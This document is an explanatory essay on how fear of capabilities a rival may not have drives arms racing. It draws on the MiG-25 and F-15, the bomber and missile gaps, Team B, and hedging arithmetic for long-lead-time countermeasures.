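# Fear of vulnerability and arms racing: arming against capabilities a rival may not have

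## What it means to arm against a capability a rival may not have

In an arms race, states build up their weapons largely in response to what their rivals have built or seem about to build. A major weapon often takes ten years or more to enter service after the decision to build it, a delay planners call the lead time. A defence ministry that waits until a rival's new weapon appears may have to face it unprepared for most of a decade. So ministries arm against forecasts, some of which turn out to be wrong. Even when a forecast is wrong, the rival has to take the resulting weapons into account.

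### Capability, intention and the security dilemma

Planners separate capability from intention. Capability is what a state's forces can do, such as how far a bomber can fly or how accurately a missile can land, and intention is what the state's leaders mean to do with those forces. Capabilities change slowly, and test flights and photographs give some evidence of them. Intentions leave fewer traces, and a new government can change them quickly. In the RAND Corporation study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) apply this distinction to nuclear forces. A state that can destroy its rival's missiles may have no wish to do so, but the rival cannot be sure of that.

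A rival's perceived capability is what a state believes the rival can do now or will be able to do by a given date. It matters most where the state has a vulnerability, meaning exposure to an attack or coercion it could not prevent or answer. The state may then adopt a countermeasure, which is a weapon, deployment or change of posture that cancels the perceived capability. A countermeasure is a hedge if the state adopts it before knowing whether the threat will appear.

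In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this trap the security dilemma. One state arms for its own safety. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, becomes less safe, and arms too. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. A state that can protect itself with fixed fortifications alarms its neighbours much less, because fortifications cannot be used to invade anyone.

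Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. As missiles grew more accurate, fixed silos became easier to destroy, and according to Geist and Lohn, the United States, Russia and China turned to submarines or mobile launchers. Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire missiles, and they survive by moving and hiding.

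A state that loses its second-strike force loses its means of deterring a nuclear attack, so even a rumour of a new counterforce weapon gets attention. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, quote Alain Enthoven, an aide to US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who argued that the United States had to offset any Soviet step that weakened its ability to retaliate. He said that Soviet planners, even if they wanted only to deter, would see American missiles as a possible first-strike force and take steps of their own.

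### The claim, and what would test it

The claim is that a state's response depends on what it believes about a rival's capability and what it would lose if that belief were true. The real capability affects the response only through the evidence it leaves. A state can therefore build weapons against a capability its rival does not have, or will not have for years. When a state could lose its whole second-strike force, even a weak belief may be enough to make it arm. Some governments then turn to worst-case planning, preparing for the most dangerous capability the evidence allows, whether or not it is the most likely one.

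Some would dispute that beliefs stray far from facts. In setting out the theory of deterrence, Kugler and colleagues assume that the superpowers had enough intelligence to form a realistic picture of what each had to fear from the other. If so, fear would follow real weapons closely and the claim would add little. Kugler and colleagues also describe a different explanation of arming, in which this year's military budget grows mainly out of last year's, under pressure from the armed services and their allies at home. On that view, a foreign threat may accompany a weapons programme without having caused it.

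Evidence can settle some of this, provided that four situations are kept apart:

- The rival has the capability.
- The rival has it, but in smaller numbers or of lower quality than the state believes.
- The rival is seeking it and may get it later than feared, or never.
- Nobody can build it with the means of the time.

When the rival really has the capability, and the state judges it correctly, a response reveals nothing about the power of belief. A government that reacted only to facts would buy the same weapons as one that reacted to its fears. Only the other three situations test the claim, because there belief and fact come apart. (Underestimating a rival is the same error in reverse. A state does not arm against a danger it does not believe in, however real the danger is.)

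In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American experts wrongly credited the Soviet Union with a lead in long-range missiles. A rival may also explore a capability and never obtain it, as Germany did with the atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb first did so because they feared a German one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments chief and his physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The American effort went ahead and took up 0.4 percent of the country's economic output in 1944. Soviet spies stole information from it, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

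Yet the same essay argues that the American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they could find out. A decision can be reasonable even if it rests on a mistaken belief. The essay uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly suits a state's security environment, and it acknowledges that some mistaken build-ups do little harm.

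Weapons that nobody can build are the hardest to document, because engineers seldom prove that something is impossible. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as the historical example of a technology that could start an arms race even if it didn't work. They add that a system for finding and targeting a rival's missiles could upset the nuclear balance merely by being perceived as capable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a related worry from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something unachievable.

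Planners rarely know at the time which of the four situations they are in. One weapon can also fit more than one of them. For example, it may be as fast as feared but have a much shorter range.

### The B-70, the MiG-25 and the F-15

Three Cold War aircraft illustrate this well, though the popular account is neater than the record. In that account, the United States planned the B-70, a bomber able to fly at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union designed the MiG-25 interceptor to shoot it down. The B-70 never entered service. Western analysts then mistook the MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat, for an agile fighter, and the US Air Force designed the F-15 to beat it. In 1976 a defector flew a MiG-25 to Japan, and the feared aircraft proved to be crude.

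#### From the bomber to the interceptor

In early 1958, the Soviet air defence forces asked for a new interceptor that could reach 3,000 kilometres an hour and an altitude of 27 kilometres. American bombers were getting faster with each generation, and the B-70 was in development. Time's *Intelligence bonanza or bust*, published weeks after the defection, says the MiG-25 was meant to shoot down the B-70. Military Review's *MiG-25 unattainable record holder*, from a popular military website, adds the B-58, a Mach 2 bomber that did enter service, and the A-12 and SR-71 spy planes. MILAVIA's *MiG-25 History*, on an aviation enthusiasts' site, reports that the Mikoyan design bureau later named the A-12 programme as the main reason for the MiG-25, and notes that work on the MiG-25 continued after work on the B-70 stopped.

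The bureau began work on the MiG-25 in mid-1959, about a year before Soviet intelligence learned of the A-12, so the spy plane can hardly have started the project, though it may well have kept it going. These are secondary accounts, and they disagree about when serious design work began. Military Review dates the government's decision to February 1961, while MILAVIA places the design work in 1962. On this evidence, the B-70 was one of several causes of the MiG-25, which was meant to counter some aircraft that existed as well as a bomber that never entered service.

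The MiG-25's original task shrank quickly. The National Interest's *Russia's Supersonic MiG-25 Interceptor Was Nearly Obsolete the Day It First Flew* explains that the United States, worried about Soviet surface-to-air missiles, gave up the B-70, retired the B-58 early and planned to fly its bombers in at low altitude. The MiG-25 was badly suited to stopping low-flying bombers because its early radar could not guide missiles against aircraft far below it. The reconnaissance version proved most useful, since it flew too high and too fast for most defences.

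#### What the West got wrong

Western observers saw the MiG-25 at a Moscow air show in July 1967. A museum-digital catalogue entry, repeating an encyclopaedia text, gives the familiar account that its large wing suggested a huge and highly manoeuvrable fighter. In fact, the wing had to be large because the aircraft was heavy. According to HistoryNet, Soviet industry had little experience working titanium and used steel, so a MiG-25 with fuel but no weapons weighed about 64,000 pounds.

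Some analysts may have made that mistake about the wing, but the Air Force's own arguments, traced in Jacob Neufeld's history of the F-15 in Air Power History (2001), suggest a different one. In its formal requirement for a new aircraft, issued in February 1968, Tactical Air Command, the branch that flew the fighters, rated the Foxbat above existing and planned American fighters in speed, ceiling and endurance. A year later, when industry critics said that the F-15 could not defeat the Foxbat, Air Force officers assured Congress that the F-15 would easily out-turn it. They said the F-15 would have a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.1, against the Foxbat's 0.78, giving it better climb and acceleration. Each square foot of its wing would carry 65 pounds, against the Foxbat's 98, allowing tighter turns. The Air Force was therefore already describing the Foxbat as a poor dogfighter seven years before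 anyone in the West could inspect one.

The error about range was clearer. Time reported that the defector's aircraft had a maximum range of 1,200 miles, compared with 2,100 for the older American F-4. But the United States had tracked the reconnaissance version over much longer distances in the Middle East.

#### How far the Foxbat shaped the F-15

According to the chronology in Air Power History, the fighter studies began in 1965, more than two years before the Foxbat appeared at the air show. The war in Vietnam made them urgent. In April 1965, old and supposedly obsolete MiGs shot down two American F-105s. In October, Tactical Air Command lowered the top speed it wanted from Mach 3 to Mach 2.5, which cut the cost of each aircraft by 35 to 40 percent. By the spring of 1967, the designers had arrived at a 40,000-pound fighter with a top speed between Mach 2.3 and 2.5. This chronology does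 not support the claim in The National Interest's *A Russian Pilot Defected with a MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet* that the Air Force "radically revised" its requirements once the Foxbat appeared.

The F-15's top speed hardly changed, though one would expect it to change first if fear of the Foxbat had driven the design. By November 1973 the aircraft had flown in tests at a little over Mach 2.3.

The MiG-25 Foxbat did affect the F-15's weapons. The Air Force wanted a pure dogfighter but made one compromise, having the design accommodate the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could climb to a target far above. The United States also began work on the Seek Bat, a new long-range missile intended specifically to counter the MiG-25. The Seek Bat never entered service, but it is a better example of arming against a perceived capability than the F-15.

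The Foxbat also helped the Air Force win support in Washington for the F-15, which it already wanted for other reasons. Pierre Sprey, a Pentagon analyst, proposed a much smaller and cheaper fighter of 25,000 pounds. The Air Force and the Navy rejected it, arguing partly that only the F-15 and the Navy's F-14 could deal with the Foxbat. The Air Force also feared losing money to the Navy's fighter, and Air Power History credits that fear with uniting the Air Force's quarrelling factions. The domestic explanation of arming therefore has considerable force in this case.

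#### The defection

Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air defence pilot, landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan on 6 September 1976, and American and Japanese teams took it apart. *USSR/JAPAN* (1976), a declassified American intelligence brief, describes work around the clock but says some questions would stay open because answering them required detailed laboratory tests that nobody had planned. *Time* reported outdated electronics and clumsily riveted patches, but also engines as advanced as anything from General Electric or Rolls-Royce. Belenko had flown without missiles, so the experts could not judge the aircraft's full fighting strength. The aircraft could fly faster than Mach 3, but doing so risked wrecking the engines, and Soviet pilots had orders to stay below Mach 2.83.

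Time observed that the inspection had made the MiG-25 a weaker argument for spending more on American fighters. The inspection came too late to affect the F-15. The Air Force had chosen the manufacturer in December 1969, and the aircraft first flew in July 1972 and entered service in January 1976, eight months before Belenko landed. Better information might not have led to a different aircraft, since the Air Force also needed a fighter that could beat other, more nimble MiGs. The F-15 went on to win more than a hundred air combats without a loss.

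The Soviet government ordered a better radar for the MiG-25 on 4 November 1976 because its rival had learned the weaknesses of the existing one from the affair. The new radar allowed later versions of the aircraft to attack targets flying below them.

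## How thin evidence became a bomber gap and a missile gap

Western analysts who misjudged the MiG-25 had at least seen the aircraft. In the 1950s, American analysts had to forecast how many bombers and long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have several years later, even though they had seen few of the bombers and none of the missiles.

They set out these forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed written judgements of the US intelligence agencies. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The estimates, and leaks from them, contributed to belief in a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s and then a "missile gap". Both times, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead.

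### From an air display to 500 bombers

At the Aviation Day display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted ten new Soviet heavy bombers, which NATO called Bisons, then nine, then nine more. In an account reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence assumed about half the fleet had taken part and concluded that the Soviet Union had built more than fifty.

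The attachés may have counted the same aircraft several times. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, ten Bisons apparently flew around and came back in different formations. In a JFK Library panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali tells this story as fact, but Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed it.

The long-range forecast came mostly from the Fili factory in Moscow, which built all the Bisons. Analysts worked out its floor space from German aerial photographs of the Second World War, and attachés watched for take-offs and new buildings. No American could go inside, so Air Force Intelligence assumed that:

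- the factory used its floor space as efficiently as possible;
- it worked two shifts;
- its output would rise along the "learning curve" that American aircraft companies had measured in their own plants;
- the Soviet Union would open a second factory once the first reached its peak.

This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 to destroy what analysts thought were its targets. The match seemed to confirm the factory figure, but that figure already assumed that the Soviet Union was in a great hurry to build bombers, which nobody had shown.

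Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will think and act as one would oneself. Analysts did this openly when they applied the American learning curve to Soviet bomber production, and less openly when they assumed that Soviet leaders would want the kind of bomber fleet the US Air Force wanted.

The CIA had no authority at the time to analyse Soviet forces, but its economists, under Edward Proctor, were responsible for estimating Soviet military spending and knew how to read factory markings. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left too little time for the factory to have built the missing aircraft. The economists concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and so was producing about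 half as many as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits photographs taken by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, from the summer of 1956 with disproving an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. The photographs could not show future production. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of November 1957 still projected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960, though it called any such figure highly tentative.

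| Date of estimate | Agency | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | National estimate | 500 by 1960 or 1961 |
| Mid-1950s | Air Force, highest figure | 600–800 Bisons |
| November 1957 | National estimate | 400–600 in 1960, including tankers |
| November 1957 | Air Force | 400–600 in 1960, not counting tankers |
| November 1957 | Navy | 400 in 1960 |
| 1958 | National estimate | 100–200 in 1960; 150–250 in 1961 |
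| Mid-1961 | National estimate of the existing force | About 150 |

The steep fall between 1957 and 1958 appears in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, then on the White House staff, compared the two years' estimates. The agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had probably abandoned a rapid build-up of its current heavy bombers.

Kaplan argues that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, settled the dispute. Analysts could now give up the idea of a large Soviet bomber force without changing their view of Soviet aims, since a government that wanted a large nuclear force might have chosen missiles instead.

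### From four launches to 500 missiles

The estimators knew their evidence was thin. In January 1957, an estimate circulated by the CIA (1957) described it as "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". In March, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* called positive intelligence on missiles "minimal".

In August 1957, the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October and November it launched two satellites. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, US intelligence agencies had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. They now expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

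The CIA's special estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program*, issued in December 1957, lays out the reasoning in unusual detail. The analysts knew of four launches from the new test range at Tyura Tam in Kazakhstan. Two had carried the satellites, and the other two might have been tests of a missile, a satellite launcher or both. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy believed that the missile's test programme had not begun. The analysts also knew of about 300 firings of shorter-range missiles since 1953, which suggested that the rockets were reliable and the crews well trained.

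They inferred from the announced weight of the second satellite that its first stage was powerful, with either two engines or one with roughly the same thrust as the pair. They could not tell which, and they had no evidence that Soviet engineers had developed either. They judged that the Soviet Union would have its first ten usable missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, after 20 to 50 test flights at a rate of up to three or four a month.

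Production was even harder to estimate, because the analysts did not know which factories were working on the missile and had no direct evidence of launch sites or of preparations to build in quantity. So they calculated what a force of 500 would require. Output would have to rise from six or seven missiles a month to about 40, which would take 10 to 14 months. With missiles for training and testing included, the total might exceed 700. The Soviet Union could deploy the force on 50 special trains or at 50 fixed sites, for between 2.2 and 3.5 billion dollars. The analysts judged that it could afford this, and concluded that it could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two years, or three at most.

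The estimate says that its figures for this programme were "selected arbitrarily", without evidence that the Soviet Union was planning it. Kaplan believes that Air Force Intelligence in effect kept the old forecast of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The estimate doesn't prove this, but it gives no other source for the number.

The agencies also circulated the conclusions separately from the discussion. A reader who saw only the conclusions would learn that the Soviet Union could probably have 500 missiles by 1962 at the latest, and that the agencies had chosen 500 arbitrarily as the mark of a "substantial" force. The agencies admitted only in the discussion that they had no direct evidence of mass production.

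### Projections and later counts

Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staff member, gives a widely used account of the dispute in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He writes that in late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force projected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

The CIA's December 1957 estimate includes both projections on a single timetable. The 100 missiles could come between mid-1959 and mid-1960, and the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Air Force Intelligence agreed with the estimate. The Air Force may have favoured the earliest date for 500 in its own papers, but the agencies did not formally split until later. Kaplan attributes a forecast of 500 by the end of 1962 to the November 1957 estimate, but that estimate's summary mentions only about ten prototypes in 1959. The 1958 estimate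 contains a very similar forecast, which John Eisenhower summarised as 500 in 1962 or possibly 1961.

The table below compares the estimates with a later count. Most of its figures come from a once-classified history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in Bird and Bird. The December 1957 row is derived from that estimate's timetable and counts missiles at launch sites, while the later count is of launchers.

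| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | 100–500 | 100–500 | 500 | – |
| February 1960 | Majority | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | – | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 35 | About 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | A few | About 50 | – | 200 |
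| June 1961 | Majority | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | – | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

Thielmann's count of two missiles at the end of 1960 is later but lower than the count of four launchers in mid-1960, probably because one counts missiles and the other counts launchers, perhaps including the pads at the test range. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that there were 10 to 25 working launchers, which was still too high. These differences are small compared with a forecast of several hundred.

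The United States was ahead for almost all of the supposed missile gap. Thielmann notes that its first ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during this period.

Public debate made the comparison worse. Critics compared an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could build with the number the United States had planned and budgeted for.

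### Who enlarged the fear

The Air Force had the most to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles, because a larger Soviet force meant more targets for American bombers and missiles and more American losses to plan for. Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, went further than the Air Force itself. Kaplan describes briefings in which George Keegan and James Walsh claimed that the Soviet Union had hidden ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Such claims are almost impossible to refute, because a photograph of a monastery would seem to support the claim that missiles were hidden there.

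A service's self-interest didn't make its estimate wrong, however. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from low estimates of the Soviet threat, but their estimates came closest to the truth. Analysts elsewhere discounted those estimates partly because the motive was obvious.

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, took the Air Force case to Congress. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that the Soviet Union had tested far more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. A search of the evidence found no others. Lanphier then argued that six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests. He was right that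 the two figures were inconsistent, but he wrongly concluded that the CIA had undercounted the tests, when the the forecast was the figure he should have doubted.

President Eisenhower had asked the Gaither Committee for a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians. Its report of November 1957 went well beyond that, warning that a Soviet missile attack could soon destroy the American bombers on the ground and calling for increasing the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The report was secret, but its main points reached the newspapers within weeks. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, had been making a similar case about the bombers. After 1958 they no longer received the national estimates and saw mainly Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles and thought this cautious, unaware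 that some agencies expected only 50.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and again in 1960, when he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Thielmann acknowledges that the estimates given to Kennedy were too high, but a paper he cites argues that Kennedy preferred Air Force figures to what administration officials told him. In a secret recording that the JFK Library played before its panel, Kennedy joked as president that he was one of those who had spread the myth.

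Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did more than any American to make the danger believable. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and that June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. Naftali says he bluffed out of weakness, because he was cutting conventional forces while he waited for better missiles and feared that the United States would take advantage in the meantime. Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados, speaking on the same panel, said that a Soviet spy on the Joint Chiefs' staff could read the American estimates.

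### Which American weapons followed

The fear sped up the development and production of several weapons that the United States was already working on. The Air Force had ordered the B-52 bomber in 1951, three years before the Bison appeared. In 1955 and 1956, Eisenhower's government raised the production rate, and after hearings chaired by Symington, Congress added roughly $900 million that the president had not requested.

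The pattern was similar for missiles. Atlas had been a top priority since 1955, and in 1956 the Navy had chosen Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire. After Sputnik, the government brought Polaris forward by several years, and the first submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile kept ready in an underground silo, is a better example of a response to Sputnik. The Defense Department approved its development in February 1958, although Air Force engineers had already been studying the idea.

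The Air Force was also selective about the proposed countermeasures for its bombers. It spread them over more bases and kept some in the air, which required more aircraft and wore them out sooner. It refused to build hardened shelters, which it said might cost $10 billion or more. Kaplan suspects it really objected because sheltering the bombers would have weakened the case for buying new ones.

In March 1961, Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines and a doubling of Minuteman production capacity. Six months later, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The American programme still grew to 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Fear of a missile gap can explain much of the haste between 1957 and 1961, but not the orders placed after the gap had disappeared.

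### The analysts' defence

Soviet secrecy made it hard to rule out a large missile force, because analysts had to look everywhere one could be. Gene Poteat, a former CIA engineer, told a JFK Library audience that the agency did not have a single case officer in the Soviet Union in those years. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and rated no other site even probable. But the U-2 had not photographed every region, and its flights over the Soviet Union ended that May, when Soviet forces shot one of the planes down. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, the intelligence agencies still judged that mass production of missiles had probably begun in early 1959, though they admitted that they had no direct evidence of the production rate.

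The analysts' central mistake was understandable. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and they expected it to deploy what it tested. But crews could not store the SS-6's very cold liquid fuel in the missile for long, and each missile needed an enormous launch site, so Soviet leaders built only a handful and waited for its successors.

The official figures did fall before the 1960 election. The CIA (1959) explained that the agencies had moved their estimated date for the first Soviet ICBMs six months later because the Soviet Union had test-fired fewer missiles than expected. In August 1959 an outside panel counted 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then, and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. In the estimate that followed, the majority forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. That was well below the 400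 to 500 that, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* adopted in February 1960, would give the Soviet Union very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's bases.

This improvement did not continue through the election year. Between February and August 1960, the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. The CIA chose 400, in the middle of the earlier range. Even the lower figures in the February estimate assumed one factory working at full output, and the higher figures assumed two.

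When the analysts adopted a more careful method, the administration's critics saw it as a way of hiding the danger. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviet Union would probably do, while earlier ones had described what it could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed, and a Senate counsel questioned Dulles for an afternoon.

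American experience could correct the estimates as well as distort them. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used what American contractors knew about building launch sites to judge that a large Soviet programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of a workforce that size. Doubts remained until satellite photographs in 1961 showed how few launch sites there were.

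### Team B and the particle beam

By the 1970s, many critics accused the CIA of the opposite error. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American officials had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile numbers during the 1960s. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let three panels of outsiders examine secret evidence and write competing assessments. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B.

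Its members accused the agencies of mirror-imaging. They said American analysts believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, while those leaders were preparing to fight and win one. Some evidence supported this criticism. Soviet military writing discussed how to win a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union was deploying large numbers of accurate missiles with several warheads each.

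Team B then assumed the worst where it lacked evidence. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. It also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' regular estimates, written between 1974 and 1986, had also overestimated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its long-range nuclear forces. Pressure from Team B and its supporters may explain some of this, but the overestimates are hard to reconcile with the charge that the agencies had been complacent.

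In May 1977 the magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology reported that the Soviet Union was close to a weapon that could destroy incoming missiles with a beam of charged particles. The chief advocate of this view was George Keegan, who had given the briefings about missiles in monasteries and later headed Air Force Intelligence, retiring a few months before the article appeared. His main evidence was satellite photographs of a heavily built site near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test area in Kazakhstan, where workers were installing large steel spheres. Keegan thought nuclear explosions inside the spheres would power the beam.

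Other government analysts could not explain the site either, but most doubted it housed a weapon, and President Carter and his defense secretary, Harold Brown, publicly rejected the report. After the Cold War, Americans learned that Soviet engineers had used the site to test nuclear-powered rocket engines.

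## Why planners prepare for weapons that may never work

Most American analysts doubted that the Soviet Union had a particle-beam weapon. But a planner who thinks a threat is unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for it, because a countermeasure can take longer to build than the warning time allows.

### The arithmetic of a hedge

Suppose a countermeasure takes eight years to build, and intelligence would reveal the rival's new weapon three years before it enters service. A ministry that waits for that warning gets its countermeasure five years late, so to be ready on time it has to commit to building five years before it has the evidence.

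In late 1966, McNamara estimated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the United States would probably detect tests of a Soviet missile with several separately aimed warheads about two years before the missile was ready. The United States took about six years to field its own, from the decision in November 1964 to the first deployment in 1970. At that pace, if it had waited to detect Soviet tests before starting, it could have been about four years behind.

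The simplest rule is to hedge when the probability of the threat, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the hedge:

*probability × loss > cost of the hedge*

Suppose a threat has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a hedge that costs 3 would prevent that loss. The expected loss is 5, so the hedge saves 2 on average. Buying it is sound, even though 19 times out of 20 the threat never appears and the money looks wasted.

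This version of the rule leaves out the rival's response. If the rival feels threatened by the hedge and responds in a way that costs the first state a further 4, the total cost is 7, which is more than the expected loss of 5. The state would then do better to accept the risk.

The table shows how likely a threat must be before a hedge costing 3 is worth buying.

| Loss if the threat appears | Share of the loss the hedge removes | Cost of the rival's answer | Hedge pays above |
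|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | All | 4 | 7% |
| 100 | Half | 0 | 6% |
| 1,000 | All | 4 | 0.7% |

When a rival's weapon could cause a very large loss, almost any probability that it will work justifies preparing for it. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance for a weapon that nobody has seen, so in practice planners decide based on the size of the loss.

A ministry can also hedge in stages. Suppose the full program costs 3, and spending 1 of that on research shortens the remaining work to three years. The ministry can then wait for a warning about the rival's weapon and spend the other 2 only if it comes. If the chance of a warning is 5%, the expected cost falls from 3 to 1.1, and the rival has less to react to in the meantime. This fails if the warning comes late or if nobody believes it.

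In the mid-1960s, the United States prepared for a possible Soviet missile defence by researching penetration aids, the decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past defences. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon planning paper, put the cost of a year's research at $73.8 million for the Air Force and $41.3 million for Polaris. According to the paper, this research would allow the United States to deploy the aids, if needed, within the warning time that intelligence could give of a Soviet defence.

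### Worst-case planning

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. The word "plausible" matters because no planner has the money to prepare for every conceivable danger, and someone has to decide which ones to leave out.

McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry if they reached it. The United States kept the rest as a margin because a Soviet first strike might destroy many of the weapons before launch and Soviet defences might stop others.

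Worst-case estimates are also hard to disprove, because they usually concern the future. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a series of estimates from 1946 to 1952 that assessed the worst that Soviet forces might be able to do, usually a year and a half to two years ahead. As time passed, the date moved later by the same amount. Separate papers covered the likelihood of war.

But a cautious planner is sometimes right. In November 1965 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 250 SS-11 missiles in service by mid-1968. A year later they raised that estimate to 320 to 400. McNamara reported that the faster Soviet build-up was still within the "higher than expected" case his department had used to plan American forces. If the department had planned only for the most likely case, it would have had to catch up.

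### The Tallinn line

Missile defence is a good test of this reasoning. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to destroy incoming warheads, so it can weaken a rival's second-strike force without destroying any missiles on the ground. The rival can't easily find out how well the system would work, because only a nuclear attack would test it fully.

Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces one such case from the first photographs to the last dissent. In July 1964 an American satellite photographed two unfamiliar missile sites under construction, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The photographs showed roads, fences, buildings and launch positions, but no missiles or radars. The sites could have been for shooting down aircraft, warheads or both.

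American analysts already knew that the Soviet Union was working on missile defence. In November 1964 it paraded a large missile that NATO called the Galosh, and the announcer said it could intercept ballistic missiles at great distances. The Galosh was for a system around Moscow, separate from the Tallinn sites. That December, the National Intelligence Estimate gave reasons to connect the Tallinn sites with missile defence as well, though it called any judgement premature.

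The Moscow system was too small to worry American planners for long. Soviet designers planned 128 interceptors but eventually installed 64. By 1966 the United States had over 800 Minuteman and about 650 Polaris missiles. An attacker can defeat any such system by exhaustion, sending more warheads than the defender has interceptors. In Manteuffel's example, if an attacker sends 150 warheads against 100 interceptors, at least 50 get through.

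Exhausting the Tallinn system would have been much harder. The Soviet Union eventually built it at more than 100 sites, each with 18 to 30 launchers, or at least 1,800 in total. If each launcher could have stopped even a few warheads, the nuclear balance might have changed.

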